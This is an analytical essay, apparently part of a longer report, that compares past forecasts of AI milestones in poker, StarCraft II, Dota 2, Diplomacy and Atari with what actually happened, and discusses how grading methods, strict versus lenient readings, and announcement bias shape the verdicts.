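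| Forecast | Predicted date | Result on the lenient reading | Error in years | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling, May 2015: mastery of no-limit poker | May 2017 | Libratus, January 2017 | 0.3 too late | Met |
| Spice and Watts, May 2015: program clearly better than heads-up professionals | May 2016 | Libratus, January 2017 | 0.7 too early | Met |
| 2016 survey: good enough to win the World Series of Poker | mid-2019 | Pluribus, July 2019 | about 0 | Undecided: no tournament test |
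| 2016 survey: win half its StarCraft II games against the best players, from video | mid-2021 | AlphaStar, December 2018 (MaNa) or November 2019 (Serral) | 2.5 or 1.6 too late | Undecided: no test from video |
| Brundage, January 2017: beat a StarCraft professional | end of 2018 | AlphaStar, December 2018 | about 0 | Met |
| Metaculus, final median: beat a StarCraft II professional | August 2019 | AlphaStar, announced January 2019 | 0.5 too late | Met |
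| OpenAI, August 2017: beat a top Dota 2 team | August 2018 | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 0.6 too early | Missed: reduced game |
| Korzekwa's respondents, early 2019: clearly superhuman StarCraft from the screen, at human speed | early 2021 | None | more than 5 too early | Missed |
| Brown, 2019: success at Diplomacy | about 2029 | Cicero, October 2022 | about 7 too late | Undecided: success not defined |
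| Kokotajlo, August 2021: Diplomacy at the level of human experts | 2025 | Cicero, October 2022 | 2 to 3 too late | Undecided: short, anonymous games |
| Metaculus, December 2024: superhuman Diplomacy | November 2025 | None | at least 1 too early | Missed |

Five forecasts were too late, four were too early and two were about right, so a simple count shows no bias. The size of the errors depended on the level of play each forecast required. All three forecasts that were more than a year too late were about matching strong human players, while the two that were at least a year too early were about playing clearly better than any human. The other two early forecasts, from Carnegie Mellon's press office and OpenAI, were about the developers' own programs and missed by less than a year.

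*Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) reviews two more forecasts that fit this pattern. In February 2019, shortly after AlphaStar's first wins became public, Irpan gave it a little over a 50% chance of being able to beat any professional within a year, in any match-up and on any maps, even with limits on its speed. In July, when Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on the public ladder, Irpan expected it to beat everyone there. It won 61 of 90 games, and Irpan called the July prediction "decidedly wrong". By November, Irpan had lowered the probability of the February forecast to about 45%. AlphaStar's four wins in five games against Serral are some evidence for that forecast, but they do not show that it could beat any professional in any match-up.

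Strict and lenient readings can produce different verdicts even within one organisation. In *Atari early*, written for AI Impacts, the research project that published the 2016 survey, Grace (2020) said that AI seemed close to the StarCraft milestone but had not met it exactly as stated. Six months later, another AI Impacts page (2020) gave 2018 as the year when StarCraft programs became superhuman. It added that AlphaStar would compare less well with humans if it could not give commands faster than they can.

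### The chance the panel gave each result

The dates alone don't show how confident the forecasters were. The 2016 panel gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and drawing straight lines between these points gives a rough estimate of the chance by any date in between.

For poker, the median answers were one, three and five and a half years. Between the second answer (a 50% chance) and the third (90%), the chance rises by 40 percentage points in two and a half years, or 16 points a year. *Science* published the Pluribus result 3.11 years after the middle of the survey period, so the panel's answers imply a chance of about 52% by then (50% plus 0.11 × 16).

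For StarCraft, the forecasts were two, five and ten years. AlphaStar's paper appeared in *Nature* in October 2019, 3.42 years after the forecasts. The forecast chance rises from 10% at two years to 50% at five, or about 13.3 percentage points a year, so at 3.42 years it was 10% plus 1.42 × 13.3, or about 29%.

Both figures are probably too high, because the tasks may have been feasible, in the survey's sense, up to a year before the results. Moving each date back by a year lowers the chances considerably.

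| Milestone | Chance by the date of the result | Chance one year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Poker (Pluribus) | 52% | 32% |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar, lenient reading) | 29% | 16% |

All four figures are compatible with a well-calibrated panel. Even with the one-year allowance, two independent events would both happen before such a panel's forecast probability reached 32% about one time in ten. These two events both depended on the general pace of machine learning, so they were more likely to arrive early together than independent events would be.

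Respondents who were given fixed years thought early dates were more likely. If we assume, crudely, that their probabilities rose in a straight line from zero on the day of the survey to their ten-year figures, the chance of success was about 22% for poker by July 2019 and 19% for StarCraft by October 2019.

Brundage and the Metaculus forecasters also gave an early StarCraft win a substantial chance.

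### One survey, three different errors

Researchers have combined the 2016 answers in several ways, and the choice of method affects the poker verdict more than any dispute about Pluribus does. The table compares each method's median with July 2019 for poker and November 2019 for StarCraft.

| Method | Poker: years too late | StarCraft II: years too late |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the people who named dates | about 0 | 1.6 |
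| Average of all curves (Grace and colleagues) | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Median shape and median scale (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 | 3.4 |

The poker forecast looks almost perfect in the first row and clearly pessimistic in the last. The first row is the better guide for events that came after only three years, because the other rows depend on fitted curves for that period.

Even so, on the lenient reading, the StarCraft forecast is one and a half to three and a half years too late, depending on the method.

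### How the whole survey scored

Two of the survey's 32 milestones are too few to judge the panel by. Levermore graded all 32 as of February 2023 and counted 10 as met, while the panel had expected about nine. The panel had forecast when each milestone would be "feasible", so Levermore allowed a year between a milestone becoming feasible and being met, and used the chances the panel had given for five and a half years after the survey.

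Levermore reduced these chances to one number by averaging the Brier scores of all the milestones. The panel had given poker a 90% chance by then, and Levermore counted it as met, so it scored (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of 10%, 50% and 90%, which put StarCraft at 50%. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met, so the dispute over whether AlphaStar had met it did not affect the average.

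The average Brier score over the 32 milestones was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Levermore's rounding hardly affected this, since interpolating linearly between the published medians would give 0.22.

Levermore then tested whether the panel would have scored better if all its dates had been later or earlier. Moving every date 1.5 times further away raised the score from 0.21 to 0.27 (0.26 in Levermore's summary), and moving every date closer by the same factor raised it to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. These tests suggest that the panel was neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall, but they may exaggerate how much the shifts raised the score. Applying the same rounding rule to the published medians reproduces the original 0.21, but gives only 0.24 when the dates are moved later by a factor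 of 1.5 and 0.25 when they are moved earlier.

The panel was much less successful at predicting which tasks AI would master first. AI had met four of the eight milestones to which the panel gave at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks a 28% chance, the panel's own average, would have scored 0.22. Levermore got a worse score, 0.31, after randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, and concluded that the panel knew something about the order. But that was only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the panel's order contained only a little information.

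Six tasks accounted for more than 70% of the panel's total penalty. The panel had considered them unlikely to be achieved by then, but Levermore counted them as met. They involved video, speech, code, answering questions and explaining a program's moves, and none required a program to win a game.

### Why the graders disagree

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with very different numbers. They found that AI had met two of the milestones by 1 January 2022, compared with an expected 3.92. To test the difference, they ran 10,000 simulations, using the panel's probabilities to decide at random whether AI had met each milestone. In 95% of the simulations, AI met between one and seven milestones. Two is within this range, so they found no statistically significant error. But the range is so wide that the panel could have expected nearly twice as much progress as there was, or only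 half as much, and still passed the test.

Going by the median dates alone, Alexander counted six of the 2016 forecasts as too early and six as too late. By his count, AI had missed only one of the panel's 90% dates, the one for Angry Birds. The essay's table seems to show eight forecasts that were too early, including StarCraft, for which it gives a median of 2020 instead of 2021. Either count supports the conclusion that the panel had no strong bias.

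The three analyses differ partly because they have different cut-off dates. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with five milestones, but Zhang and colleagues' cut-off came before its release. Zhang and colleagues' paper also gives the 2016 answers for only 20 of the 32 tasks, which probably explains much of the difference between their expected total and Levermore's.

The graders also disagreed about which milestones had been met. In March 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the standard human scores on 57 Atari 2600 games. Zhang and colleagues counted the survey's Atari milestone as met, but Levermore and Alexander did not. Levermore and Alexander also disagreed with each other about whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks.

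In her article on Agent57, Grace judged whether the Atari milestone was "feasible" by asking of each clause whether DeepMind had met it or could do so within a year. The milestone covered "all Atari games", and there are hundreds, but earlier researchers had picked 50 of the 57 test games at random from a list of eligible games. A program that played a random sample well could probably learn the rest without much extra work. She was less sure about the human standard, because the professional testers had practised each game for only about two hours and higher scores were easy to find online. She concluded that the milestone was more likely than not feasible.

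Levermore's finding that AI had progressed more slowly at games than the panel expected is mostly a result of reading the questions strictly. Seven of the 32 tasks required a program to play games well: poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Go with no more practice than a human, unfamiliar computer games, and two Atari tasks. Straight lines between the panel's dates imply that about 3.3 of them should have been feasible in time. Levermore counted only poker. The lenient reading adds Agent57 and AlphaStar, making three, almost exactly what the panel expected.

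Even so, the panel that answered the same questions in 2022 gave dates that were too late. Alexander found nine milestones that AI met earlier than this panel expected and none that it met later. AI met eight of the nine before the date by which the panel had given it a 10% chance of doing so. AI had already done some of these tasks, such as poker, when the survey began, which may have confused respondents. But that doesn't explain the error on the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

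The good scores for the 2016 forecasts therefore show only that one set of rough guesses matched the pace of AI progress over the following six years, not that machine-learning researchers are reliable forecasters of AI.

### The case that people underestimated AI

The lenient dates are the main evidence that people expected these results later than they came. AlphaStar, Cicero and Libratus arrived before the dates given in most of the recorded forecasts, and none of the forecasts for a first win over StarCraft professionals or for expert-level Diplomacy was too early. The bookmakers' odds before Libratus's match fit this pattern, implying at most a 20% chance that it would win.

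Atari is another example, though not one of the four games. By the simplest calculation, the 2016 panel's median forecast for the Atari task was 2026, with only a 10% chance by 2021. If Agent57 counts, that median was six years too late. By Zhang and colleagues' method, the 2016 median was late 2033. Their new panel in 2019 was surveyed only five or six months before Agent57 was announced, and it still expected the milestone in 2024.

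The low cost of some results, such as Pluribus's $144 base strategy and OpenAI's cheaper second Dota 2 network, also suggests that people had overestimated the difficulty. If computing power had been the main obstacle, labs should have gotten these results only when they could barely afford them. But these programs had plenty of room to improve, and a lab that found the right method earlier could have succeeded earlier.

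But these costs leave out the years of research that came first. Someone who predicted in 2016 that six-player poker needed three more years of research would have been right, even though the finished program was cheap. Low cost is better evidence about the years after each result, when developers could probably have removed some of the conditions with a little extra work. The strict versions may then have become feasible soon after the lenient ones, which would make the errors under the strict readings small too.

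### The case that they did not

The strongest objection comes from the strict readings, because no program has publicly played StarCraft at the top level from video, beaten champions at the full game of Dota 2, or shown superhuman play in Diplomacy with negotiation. The claim that a lab could have done these things is an untested opinion, and such opinions are often wrong. OpenAI, for example, missed its own target for Dota 2.

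Every forecast for 2017 that Brundage got wrong was also too optimistic, though he noted that some could only have been wrong in that direction. For example, he had predicted that a program would score at least 120% of the human level on a set of tasks, so even a score of 500% would have made the forecast correct.

The table also has only eleven forecasts. Three of them are about the same few weeks of AlphaStar's matches, and the two medians from the 2016 survey come from 20 and 12 people. The largest error, Brown's, rests on a vague estimate that he recalled only afterwards. No other forecast in the table was more than three years too late.

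Forecasters probably expected AI to reach professional and expert level somewhat later than it did, typically by zero to three years. The evidence doesn't show the same for superhuman play under fair conditions. Some people expected that soon after the first wins, and it still hasn't happened, although this may be because the labs lack interest rather than because it is technically difficult.

### Which games and which predictions get counted

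Counting only the games AI has already won makes forecasts look too late, even if they were sound. Suppose a forecaster gives 2021 as the median date for AI to win each of ten games, and AI wins five before 2021 and five afterwards. A review written in 2020 that covered only AI's wins would find every forecast too late, because it would leave out the five games AI had not yet won.

Poker, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy are famous in AI research because programs succeeded at them, so the table is skewed toward successes. The table leaves out Angry Birds, which no program had mastered when Alexander checked in 2023. Including it would add another forecast that was too early.

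Labs also choose which games to attempt, and they have good reason to prefer ones they think they can win, since a public defeat after years of work is bad publicity. But they don't choose only easy games. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) quotes Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who thought StarCraft useful for research because it was "hard in multiple ways at once". DeepMind's researchers were not sure that AlphaStar would succeed. The choice of games probably affects the record less than the choice of what to announce.

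Irpan calls this second effect announcement bias, and thinks DeepMind had historically announced things only when it was very confident of the result. The January 2019 announcement fits, since DeepMind had kept AlphaStar's ten wins private until it could present them all together. Outsiders who see only finished successes will find each one sudden and will tend to think that earlier forecasts were too pessimistic.

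Correcting for this bias is difficult, as Irpan's mistake shows. When Blizzard announced the ladder games in July 2019, Irpan assumed that DeepMind already knew AlphaStar would win, but later suspected that the companies had announced the games partly for legal reasons and that DeepMind had been confident only that the test was worth running.

### What happens when a lab stops after a win

DeepMind, OpenAI and the developers of Pluribus all ended or wound down their projects soon after their best-known results, so many strict conditions will never get a proper test. The median forecast for playing StarCraft from video was mid-2021. That date passed without a result, and the forecast's error grows each year because labs have moved on to other work. If DeepMind had kept its StarCraft team together for two more years, the forecast might have been exactly right.

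Projects also tend to stop after a win. Even a program no better than its opponent will end on a win if it keeps playing until it gets one. OpenAI kept working after its program's defeats in 2018 and retired it after the win over OG. The program's earlier private wins rule out luck as the main explanation, but nobody knows how OG would have done in a rematch after a month of practice. AlphaStar's ladder test partly avoids this problem because AlphaStar's ratings include its losses.

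Later accounts can also leave out the conditions. In November 2025, lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* said that the Dota 2 champions had "lost spectacularly 2–0" to OpenAI, but its account of the match didn't mention that the teams could choose from only 17 heroes. A reader who knew only this version would conclude that AI had mastered the full game in 2019 and judge any forecast of a later date too pessimistic.

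After a surprising result, people also look for earlier statements that it was far away, because these make a better story than a forecast that was off by six months. Brown's estimate of a decade became widely known this way, after Cicero had worked. People can also choose to make a forecast partly because it is bold. Brundage wrote that he had predicted a win over a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018 partly because it was "a more interesting prediction" than some of his others.

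The most reliable forecasts in the table are therefore the ones with probabilities that people recorded in advance and would have had to report regardless of the outcome. For the events that occurred on the lenient reading, these are Brundage's forecast, the Metaculus median for StarCraft and the two medians from the 2016 survey. Their errors range from almost zero to about two and a half years.
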